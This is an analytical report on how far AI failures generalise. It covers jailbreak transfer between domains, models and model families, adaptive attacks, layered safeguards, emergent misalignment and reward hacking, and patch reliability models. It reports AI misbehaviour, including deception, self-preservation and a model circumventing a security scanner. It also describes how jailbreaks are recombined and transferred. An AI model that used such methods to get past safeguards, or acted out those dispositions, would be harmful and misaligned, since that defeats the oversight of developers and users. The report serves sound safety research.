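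That conclusion is a little too strong. The expert worked with the same 67 ingredients and had to spread the combinations evenly over the main strategies, so there was little chance of finding anything qualitatively different. The ten pairs also come from only two models. If one model is weaker in most domains, that alone raises the correlation, even if random search poorly predicts which domain is weakest within a model.

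Biology is the clearest example of how a forecast from one domain to another can fail. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weak in the other four domains, but no combination was universal for biology on any of the four models. The likely reason is a separate safeguard. When Timm and colleagues sent biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5's service blocked more than 80% before the model produced any answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked at least 97%. Neither service blocked any explosives requests this way.

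A jailbreak for explosives on these models therefore predicted jailbreaks in other domains where the model's own refusals were the main defense, but not in the domain protected by a strong filter. A weak filter offers less protection. Grok 4.5's service blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break by the fuller estimate.

The automated judges may have made biology look somewhat safer than it was. In a check against human labels, they missed a third of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber, which made the 75% threshold harder to reach in biology. Even so, ten expert combinations reached it for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3.

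### What fixed attacks leave out

FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. It says adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

In Franco's results for Fable 5, fixed disguises worked in 0.04% of about 47,000 attempts, while the search attack worked on 5.0% of requests, a rate more than 100 times as high. About half of the search's successes came at the first step, so tests without adaptive attacks miss some that need only one step.

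This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. Franco included many requests for milder harms, such as insults and misinformation, and counted every success, whereas FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in a dangerous domain. In cybersecurity, Franco's search attack succeeded on only 0.6% of requests to Fable 5. But UK AISI's specialists did better with their own methods on both Fable 5 and pre-release versions of GPT-5.6.

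A test that every well-defended model passes can't help predict how those models will do against other attacks. Partial pooling needs some variation in scores, and if four models all have an attack success rate of zero, they could rank in any order under stronger attacks. Developers with strong safeguards therefore learn more from adaptive attacks that sometimes succeed than from additional fixed attacks that never do.

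### New jailbreaks from old parts

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence. The test could hardly have found anything else, because its toolkit consists almost entirely of known techniques. Timm and colleagues reworded published ideas for most of the prompts instead of copying them, because developers tend to block exact wordings that circulate widely. The reworded prompts often worked on two models, which suggests that the developers of those models had blocked some wordings without dealing with the underlying techniques.

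Researchers have been recombining jailbreaks for years. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 28 attacks and 12 defences and mapped how some of them built on others. It then merged the best steps of several published attacks into new ones, which broke every model tested and outperformed existing attacks. Many defences at the time targeted a single type of attack.

If most new jailbreaks are made of old ingredients, one failure is informative about untried jailbreaks that share its ingredients. It also becomes practical to look for them, because the 67 ingredients form only 2,211 pairs, which a developer could test in full, compared with more than 100 million larger combinations.

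Testing pairs would still miss some failures. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised the success rate across domains and in both weak models, while others had mixed effects. New techniques also appear, such as the search method that UK AISI announced in February 2026, which FAR.AI's toolkit excludes.

Sorting known jailbreaks into categories after the fact is weak evidence that new jailbreaks recombine known ingredients, because one can always choose categories that fit. A fairer test is to fix the list of ingredients at some date and count how many later jailbreaks need an ingredient that isn't on the list. If 5 of the next 100 do, a developer who covers every listed ingredient should still expect about one in twenty new jailbreaks to need an unlisted one.

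### Misbehaviour without an attacker

When a model misbehaves without anyone attacking it, people worry that the incident reflects a general disposition. A model that cheats on a programming task might also deceive its users or resist shutdown. Whether this worry is justified depends on how strongly different kinds of misbehaviour are correlated.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment, published in 2025, in which Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small data set) to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

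Other researchers have since produced the effect with many models and kinds of data, including bad advice on various subjects. In November 2025 Anthropic reported it in models that had learned to reward-hack, which means exploiting flaws in how their training tasks are graded. This is more relevant to deployed models than the insecure-code experiment, because a model can learn to reward-hack during ordinary training, while developers don't deliberately train their products on bad code.

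Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give the most detailed picture of how far the effect spreads. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on topics outside the training data. Their score expresses each increase as a share of the largest possible one:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

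If a behaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers, the score is 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also became less capable, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen's score may be low because the training method left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged.

Most earlier studies measured emergent misalignment with a short set of open-ended questions and reported a single rate. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate closely tracks the overall size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but does not explain 40.5% of the variation in which behaviours change. For insecure code, the rate averaged zero over the eight models, even though the score for discrimination rose by 0.18.

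The single rate explains 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% of the variation in deception. If these figures come from straight-line fits, they correspond to correlations of about 0.89 and 0.53. For a model two standard deviations above average on the short test, partial pooling would then predict hostility 1.8 standard deviations above average and deception 1.1 above. So broad misbehaviour predicts deception, but imprecisely.

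These results come from one training run per combination of model and data set, and AI judges scored the answers. Researchers also deliberately trained these models on bad data. A deployed model that misbehaves once may have done so for a different reason, so its developer shouldn't assume that the same correlations apply.

There is similar evidence from models that nobody has deliberately corrupted. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared models on 37 behaviours and found a general factor, meaning that models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on most of the others. Self-preservation was the only behaviour on which models that did well overall tended to do worse. A developer whose model scores well on honesty and fairness should therefore not count on it to accept being shut down.

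### Failures that depend on context

Misbehaviour can also be common in one context and rare in others. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3% were misaligned, even though only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

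In another experiment, researchers trained the model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Suppose a cue that triggers misbehaviour 22.3% of the time appears in one conversation in 1,000, and the model otherwise behaves well. A test of 1,000 typical conversations has an 80% chance of showing no failures. If a user then reports a failure, the developer should barely change its forecast for the average conversation but greatly raise it for conversations that resemble the reported one.

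Researchers disagree about what causes this pattern. According to one account, training on bad examples strengthens a general "bad character" that the model can take on. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data, and objects to explanations that treat models like people. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards.

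If the character account fully explained these failures, one serious failure should raise the estimated chance of failure in nearly every kind of conversation. The estimate should rise mainly for conversations that resemble the training data if the model only generalises to similar inputs. The fish experiment supports this second view of where failures occur. But the misbehaviour went well beyond poisonous recipes, which is hard to explain if the model had learned only a narrow habit. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a combination of the two views, in which a model learns different characters for different contexts.

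For the model that worked around a security scanner at OpenAI in July 2026, the search for further failures should start with other long tasks in which a security control blocks the model from reaching its goal. If the model circumvents controls there too, OpenAI should next look for deception and other misbehaviour in the same kind of task, and only then test ordinary conversations. Ordinary conversations would be easier to test first, but finding no misbehaviour in them would be little evidence about the tasks in which the model has already failed.

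## Whether one model's failure predicts another's

When someone finds a jailbreak for one company's model, other companies need to know whether their own models have the same weakness. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when several systems or safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines it as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also counts components that still work but have deficiencies that would make them fail when needed. By the NRC's definition, a model can be part of a common-cause failure before anyone has attacked it.

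### Why separately built systems fail together

The basic result comes from a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied programs that several teams write separately from the same specification, so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. Let θ be the probability that a separately built system fails on a particular input. If two such systems have nothing to do with each other, both fail on that input with probability θ². But θ is higher for some inputs than for others. Averaged over all inputs, the result is

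probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ between inputs. If every input were equally difficult, the variance would be zero and the systems would fail independently. Otherwise they fail together more often than that, even if the teams never exchanged a word.

Suppose 5% of the jailbreak prompts in a test break a typical model 80% of the time, and the rest break it about 1% of the time. The average success rate is then about 5%. Two such models would both fail on about 3.2% of prompts, roughly 13 times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. A prompt that broke one model would break the other about 65% of the time, because about 80% of successful attacks come from the more dangerous prompts, which have an 80% chance of breaking the second model too.

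The first model's failure raises the estimate for the second from 5% to 64%, again by a factor of 1 + (standard deviation / mean)². This happens whenever some prompts are harder than others for any model to refuse, even if the two models share no data, code or staff.

Experimental testing of this goes back to John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who published an experiment in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write their own version of a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the programs on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

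In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same circle. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

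Ron and colleagues found that letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. But more than half of the failures without voting came from one very faulty program, which any two sound programs can outvote. Voting helped much less against the shared mistake, because two of the three programs often had it.

### Layered safeguards

The formula also applies to the safeguards around a single model. Suppose the model's refusals let through 5% of attacks and a separate classifier misses 5%. A developer who multiplied these rates would expect 0.25% of attacks to get past both. If the same attacks are difficult for both safeguards, as in the example above, 3.2% will get past both. If an attacker already has a prompt that gets past the refusals, the classifier will miss it 64% of the time instead of 5%.

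Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the theory to systems built by different methods. Each system then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁ or θ₂, and

probability that both fail = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same attacks are difficult for both safeguards to stop, and negative if attacks that get past one tend to be easy for the other to stop. If the refusals and the classifier each have a weak spot covering 5% of attacks, and the weak spots don't overlap, only 0.09% of attacks get past both, fewer than if the safeguards failed independently. A developer who trains the classifier and the model's refusals on the same jailbreaks should expect a figure closer to 3.2%.

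Proving that two good safeguards fail independently is very hard. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. If two safeguards each let through 1 attack in 10,000, independence implies that 1 in 100 million gets past both. By the rule of three, a tester would need 300 million independent attempts, with none getting past both, to support that figure.

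Testing the safeguards together avoids having to assume that they fail independently. If 3,000 independent attempts on the complete system all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.1%, no matter how the layers depend on each other. This bound is much weaker than 1 in 100 million, but the evidence supports it.

### An experiment with 150 related models

Unrelated models can fail on the same prompts because those prompts are hard for models in general. It is harder to tell how many more failures a model shares with its relatives. The most direct evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), for which Chang, Kuo and colleagues created 150 small models with known ancestry.

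Developers train a model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict enormous amounts of text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues took 75 base models, three pretrained on each of 25 data mixtures. The three models for each mixture differed only in their random seed, a number that set the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave each base model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

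The researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these rates across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. They also looked at the tenth of prompts that worked best on the first model in each pair, and at "reliable" prompts, which worked at least nine times in ten.

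| What two models share | Correlation across prompts | Success of the first model's top prompts on the second, relative to the first | Share of the first model's reliable prompts that are reliable on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 data mixtures. Chang and colleagues tried a different set of safety examples on one mixture and found almost the same gap between shared and separate runs. Human labels on a sample of answers from four models also showed a gap, so the gap wasn't just an artefact of the automated judge.

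Reusing the same seed didn't reproduce the flaws. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with identical initial weights and data order. Models from these reruns correlated with models from the original run, and with each other, at only 0.844 on average. Graphics processors don't always perform a calculation in exactly the same way, and the differences apparently add up over a long training run. A developer that loses confidence in a model and retrains it from scratch on the same data should therefore red-team the new model too.

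The data mattered more for how often models failed than for which prompts made them fail. Differences between data mixtures accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates, though the 95% interval runs from 12% to 70%. A developer can therefore learn something about a model's average failure rate from another model with the same data, even if the prompts most likely to cause failures differ.

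### Why the best attack changes but most attacks still work

Part of the test used 91 jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts that an attacker can combine with different harmful requests. In 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, the same template worked best on both. For pairs from different runs on the same data, the figure was 27%. The best template usually changes with a new run, even though the top prompts still work 93% as often.

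But a template has to beat 90 others to be the best, and some are nearly as good. If the top three work 92%, 90% and 89% of the time on one model, and each rate shifts by up to five points on another, the best template may well change, but the original one will still work at least 87% of the time. Large leads are more stable. On a new run with the same data, a lead of 10 to 20 percentage points between two templates reversed 25.3% of the time, and a lead of more than 20 points reversed only 8.9% of the time.

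The figures for reliable prompts have a similar explanation. A prompt whose success rate falls from 92% to 88% no longer counts as "reliable", although an attacker would hardly notice the difference.

The 93% is also about what the correlation of 0.811 would lead one to expect. The automated judge counted the average prompt as successful 53% of the time. If the top prompts worked 95% of the time on the first model, the partial-pooling formula gives an estimate for the second of

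53% + 0.811 × (95% − 53%) = 87%

This is 92% of the original rate. The calculation assumes that success rates vary equally on both models, which is reasonable for two runs of the same recipe.

It also shows that 93% is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, the top prompts would still have worked 53% of the time on the second, or 56% as often as on the first. The judge missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowers the average success rate to about 28%. The models were also much easier to break than a well-defended commercial model, on which the average prompt almost never works, so an attack can lose far more of its success when moved to such a model.

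The main limit of the experiment is the size of its models. The largest had one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading commercial models, and were not protected by separate classifiers. The gap between shared and separate runs appeared at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but nobody knows whether it persists in models as large as the leading ones. Finding out would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

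### Similar models share more jailbreaks

Outsiders rarely know a commercial model's ancestry, but they can measure how similar two models are. Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). An attack transfers if it was found on one model and also succeeds on another.

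To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar activity in that model. They counted two models as similar if their lists largely agreed. They then gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another.

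By this measure, transfer was never weak between very similar models. It was also strong between some dissimilar models, as one would expect if certain prompts make almost any model fail. So when one model fails, a very similar model will probably fail in the same way, but a dissimilar one may too. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

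Jailbreaks might transfer between similar models only because of something else the models share, such as similar safety training. To test this, Angell, Brinkmann and He trained models from one family to imitate another family's answers to harmless requests. After this training, the imitator was more similar to its teacher, and jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the teacher. This suggests that similarity itself contributes to transfer, and that a weakness can depend on how a model represents ordinary text as well as on its safety training. If a company trains its model on a competitor's answers, the two models should count as related when predicting whether one's failure will occur in the other.

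In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) describe a method that needs only the models' answers. They compared 82 models from 24 providers by the content of their answers to the same prompts. To estimate how vulnerable a new model was to jailbreaks, they combined its results on a few test prompts with the known vulnerability of models that answered similarly. Even with five prompts, this predicted attack success rates better than the average for other models from the same provider did.

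They also tested whether a defence that works on one model works on similar models. The defence was an example of a refusal, which they placed before the user's request. Attack success fell by 32.7 percentage points when they borrowed the defence from the most similar model, and by 28.6 when they borrowed it from a random model of the same provider. By that measure, a same-provider model was no better a source than a random one. Under a stricter judge, the reductions were 22.1 points with the most similar model's defence and 21.2 with the same-provider model's. Choosing the most similar model may therefore have only a small practical advantage, but neither result supports assuming that models from the same company are similar.

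### Whether models from one company fail alike

Some research finds that models from the same family have very similar weaknesses. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 models with five styles of conversation, such as hypothetical scenarios and requests for help with a problem. They recorded each style's success rate for ten kinds of harm. The pattern of success rates was nearly the same across versions of Google's Gemini, with correlations above 0.9 for most combinations, and OpenAI's models were similarly consistent. Meta's two Llama 2 models also had similar patterns, but the newer Llama 3 was more vulnerable.

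The most successful style still differed between all three Gemini versions. Similarly, for small models, success rates correlated strongly but the best template usually changed. A family profile therefore predicts a model's general weaknesses better than it predicts which attack will work best on it.

A correlation of 0.9 within a family also means less if models from different companies correlate almost as strongly. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison for five models in *Manifold of Failure*. They sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirect the request was and how much authority the user claimed. An automated search then tried to fill as many cells as possible for each model. The overlap between two models is the number of cells that the search filled for both, divided by the number it filled for at least one.

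| Pair of models | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.48 |
| An Anthropic model and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| An Anthropic model and Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 | 0.69 |

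The Anthropic models overlapped no more with each other than with the other companies' models, and the closest pair came from two different companies. However, the search filled only 19% to 28% of the grid on average, and the figures for some models varied greatly between runs. The filled cells also include some where the model stayed fairly safe, so part of the overlap may come from the search method. Two random selections covering 24% of the grid would overlap by only about 0.14, but an automated search that starts from similar prompts is far from random. Munshi and colleagues' counts of cells filled by no model, one model, two models and so on are also incomplete, since they add up to 489 instead of 625.

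This is weak evidence that which company built a model doesn't matter, but it casts doubt on the claim that models from one company always fail alike. A company may build successive models from different pretraining runs and replace its safety data, while its competitors may train on much of the same public text.

Family membership matters more in direct tests of transfer. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), researchers trained an AI attacker against a small Qwen model, which it broke 88% of the time. Without further training, it succeeded 64% of the time on a much larger Qwen model, 45% on a Llama model and 43% on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. An attacker trained against Google's open-weight Gemma 3 also succeeded about 70% of the time on the company's closed models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

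These gaps could exaggerate the role of ancestry, because the larger Qwen model might be easier to break than the Llama and OpenAI models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train attackers on each family and test them on all the others. If the Llama-trained attacker also did best on Qwen, the difference would come from Qwen's general weakness.

Attacks can transfer much less often to a well-protected competitor. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on a Qwen model worked on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only about 21% of the time, and much more often on several open models. Filters around the commercial service, as well as differences between the models, may explain the low figure.

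### Models that share a base

Merged models are more clearly related to one another. Developers of open models often make them by combining the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one base model, without further training. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked whether one attack could break many merged models. They developed the attack on merges of three fine-tuned copies and tested it on merges of two others that were not used to develop it.

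The attack's average success rate on the unseen merges ranged from 61% to 89% across six base models from 2023 and 2024. It worked much less often on merges of a different base model. The success rate varied little among six ways of merging the weights, and the defences that Zhe and colleagues tried did little to reduce it. On Llama 3, for instance, the best defence lowered it from 68% to 58%.

Not every jailbreak for a base model works on its descendants. Zhe and colleagues designed their attack to work on the whole family. A standard attack developed on the base model alone succeeded in only 11% to 24% of attempts against the merges. The separate fine-tuned copies were also much less vulnerable to the family attack than the merges. An attacker can deliberately exploit what related models share, but a jailbreak found by chance may still depend on details of one model.

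### When overlap is good news

Shared failures make harm more likely when several safeguards must all fail before it occurs, but less likely when an attacker can choose between several models and needs only one to fail. In the first example, a prompt breaks at least one of the two models 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.75% if the models failed independently.

*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) found that attackers who could choose among several models did better than those limited to one, even when all the models belonged to the same family. The advantage was smaller when the models also shared a version. A government worried about the weakest available model should therefore take little comfort from variety, because an attacker has more weaknesses to choose from if competing developers' models have different ones.

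### A copy, a successor and a rival

Nuclear regulators consider whether one failure reveals a problem elsewhere. When US analysts assess a plant incident, they enter the observed failure into a risk model. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) sets out how to treat components that could fail for the same reason. An AI developer can similarly ask which parts of a failed system another model shares.

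The starting assumption should be that the jailbreak also works on a fine-tuned copy of the same model. The correlation of 0.984 is the best evidence for this, although those copies differed only in the order of their post-training examples. Jailbreaks succeeded less often on Zhe and colleagues' separate copies, which suggests that fine-tuning on new material changes a model more. Such fine-tuning can also weaken refusals and cause new failures. A flaw in a separate classifier carries over only if the copy uses the same classifier.

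For a successor version, the most important fact is whether the developer kept the old base model. If the developer only repeated or extended the post-training, the successor is closer to a fine-tuned copy. If the developer pretrained a new model, most strong jailbreaks may still work to some degree, but the old ranking of attacks is unreliable. Developers often don't disclose this, so an outsider may have to average over both possibilities. If the chance that a jailbreak carries over is 75% with the old base and 60% with a new one, and the two cases are equally likely, the estimate is about 68%. These rates come from small, weakly protected models, so new safeguards would justify a lower estimate.

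Greater capability can also make a successor harder to break. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 combinations of attacking and target models. Attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability would suggest, and later Llama releases lost that advantage. A newer model is therefore usually a harder target for the same attacker, but its developer can't assume that every old protection survived. A change such as the one between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 can also go in the opposite direction.

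How likely a jailbreak is to work on a rival's model depends mostly on how general the jailbreak is. If it already works on several unrelated models, it probably exploits a weakness they share, and the rival's model is likely to have it too. If it works on only one, the rival should raise its estimate by less, unless its own model behaves very similarly or was trained on the jailbroken model's outputs. A bypass of one company's classifier is even weaker evidence, because a competitor may have built its classifier differently.

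When a jailbreak works on one company's model, a rival can usually replay it on its own model within minutes, but a failed replay doesn't rule out the same weakness. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that its model shares the weakness, and that if it does, the exact prompt would work 60% of the time. A failed replay lowers the chance only to 29%. Five failed variants would lower it to about 1% if they were independent, but variants of one prompt tend to fail together, so the actual drop would be smaller. The rival will learn more by replaying all the prompts that worked on the other model, including the weaker ones, because the best attack on one model is often not the best on another.

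## What a patch changes

A patch is a change made after deployment to stop an observed failure. If a jailbreak found in one company's model also works on a rival's, both companies will normally patch their models. A successful patch removes the risk from that flaw, but the discovery is still evidence that the developer's methods produce such flaws, which is a reason to expect more of them.

### Twenty flaws and one fix

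Engineers describe the benefit of fixing flaws with reliability growth models, which relate a system's failure rate to the flaws that people have already found and fixed. One of the oldest is the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972. It assumes that a system starts with N flaws, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that engineers fix each flaw perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After k fixes, the failure rate is

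φ × (N − k)

If a system has 20 flaws and each causes one failure per 100 days, the system fails every 5 days on average. Fixing one flaw cuts the failure rate by 5%, which raises the average time between failures to 5.3 days. Fixing ten raises it to 10 days.

Real flaws rarely cause equal shares of failures. Suppose one of the 20 causes 60% of failures and the others cause about 2% each. The first failure has a 60% chance of coming from the largest flaw, so fixing whichever flaw caused it cuts the failure rate by 37% on average. Early patches therefore tend to reduce failures more than later ones, and a developer who extrapolates from the first few will overestimate how much later patches help.

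The model can also estimate N from how quickly discoveries slow down. If testers find a flaws in the first half of a test and b in the second, with the same effort in each half, the estimated total is

a² / (a − b)

If the first half of the record has 30 finds and the second half has 20, the estimated total, N, is 90 flaws, of which 40 remain. If the second half has 25 finds, the estimate is 180, of which 125 remain. If the second half has as many finds as the first, there is no finite estimate. A difference of five finds could easily be chance, so a short record is little help in estimating N.

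### Why the estimate can rise after a fix

Before a find, a developer usually has only a rough idea of how many flaws there are. Suppose its estimate has a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a system with 40 flaws is twice as likely to fail in the next hour as one with 20, so a failure makes the larger numbers more probable. Bayes' rule raises the expected number to m + σ²/m, and a perfect fix then removes one flaw, leaving

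m − 1 + σ²/m

The table shows the result for a developer who expected 20 flaws just before the find.

| Standard deviation of the developer's estimate | Expected number of flaws left after the fix |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 39 |

The two effects cancel out when σ² equals m. If σ² is larger, the developer should expect more flaws after the patch than before it found the flaw. Few AI developers could estimate their model's flaws as precisely as 20, give or take four or five, so the estimate should usually rise.

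Patching still helps, because without the fix the last row would be 40 instead of 39. The failure rate can also fall while the expected number of flaws rises. If the patch removes a flaw that caused 60% of failures, and discovering that flaw doubles the developer's estimate of the failures from all other flaws, the expected failure rate falls to 80% of its old level.

### Imperfect repairs

Some fixes fail, and some create new flaws. If a fix works with probability p and introduces r new flaws on average, it lowers the expected number of flaws by p − r. With p = 0.93 and r = 0.05, the first of 20 fixes cuts the failure rate by 4.4% on average, instead of the 5% expected if every fix worked and added no flaws. If only 60% of fixes worked and each introduced 0.7 new flaws on average, the system would tend to get worse with every patch.

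The risk of new flaws depends on what the developer changes. Further training alters the model's weights and can affect its behaviour on unrelated requests. A patch to a separate classifier, such as the one Anthropic made for Fable 5, doesn't change the model's weights, but it can block harmless requests or let through attacks that the old classifier stopped.

A patch can fix only part of a flaw, for example by blocking widely shared prompts but not the technique behind them. If a flaw causes 60% of failures and the patch stops a third of the attacks that exploit it, the failure rate falls by 20%.

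### Sparse or dense

One fix achieves more when flaws are sparse than when they are dense, and Bruce Schneier asked which is the case for ordinary software. According to *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post by the bug bounty company HackerOne, fixing one flaw clearly improves a program that has 6, but nobody will notice the difference in a program that has 6,000.

In 2004, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for signs that years of fixing had made programs safer. If the supply of flaws in a version is running out, people should find fewer as the version ages. Rescorla found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

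Rescorla also fitted the Goel–Okumoto model, a relative of Jelinski–Moranda in which the expected rate of discoveries after time t is N × b × e^(−bt) and the half-life of the flaws is ln 2 / b. Even without correcting for biases that exaggerate the decline, he estimated a half-life of about 2.5 years. He couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean a practically unlimited supply of flaws.

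Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They used records of code changes to work out when each flaw had entered the software, which Rescorla's database didn't reliably show. Of the 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to be chance.

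Ozment and Schechter tried seven growth models, and only one fitted their data acceptably. In that model, each fix lowers the rate of discovery by the same percentage, here about 0.9%, so early fixes lower it by a larger amount than later ones. By that model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of a total of about 129 old flaws. The formula above would put the total at about 112, but exponential models of its kind didn't fit the data.

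Growth models can be too optimistic even when discoveries are slowing. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, predicted a decline in discoveries for OpenBSD, but the longer record showed that the decline began later and was slower than predicted.

Neither side could measure how hard people were searching for flaws. Reports may fall because people lose interest in an old program, and a constant rate of reports can hide a fall in the number of remaining flaws if more people are searching. Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and 9 years of the Firefox web browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both had become more secure, although new code wasn't necessarily safer than old code. By contrast, *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities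 Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argued that modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered flaws.

In 2026, AI search tools increased the number of security flaws found in Firefox. According to monthly figures that Willison reproduces, Firefox's developers fixed between 17 and 31 security flaws a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of those 423 to a first evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Some of the flaws the AI tools found were 15 or 20 years old. The monthly count had evidently stayed low in 2025 because the existing methods could not find many of the flaws that were there.

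A team at Arizona State University used AI to search for flaws, with Mythos's results on the Linux kernel as its benchmark. The security news site WeLiveSecurity (2026) reports that the team found about 300 flaws at first, 600 after improving the models' workflow, and 1,000 after training the models on known flaws.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that developers will now be able to find them all. Early results for curl, a widely used data transfer program, seemed to support this. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that Mythos's first scan had found only one minor problem, and credited decades of careful work. But *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws. Stenberg's slides from the same month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), noted that reports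 weren't slowing down.

Stenberg also receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. A large overlap among these reports mainly shows that the tools have few flaws left to find, although such an overlap would normally suggest that few flaws remain at all.

### Which case models resemble

Narrow jailbreaks, which people find in every model, are almost certainly dense in deployed models. Universal jailbreaks may be sparse in the best-defended models, such as the four in which FAR.AI found none. But the experience with Firefox suggests that a new search method could find many of them at once.

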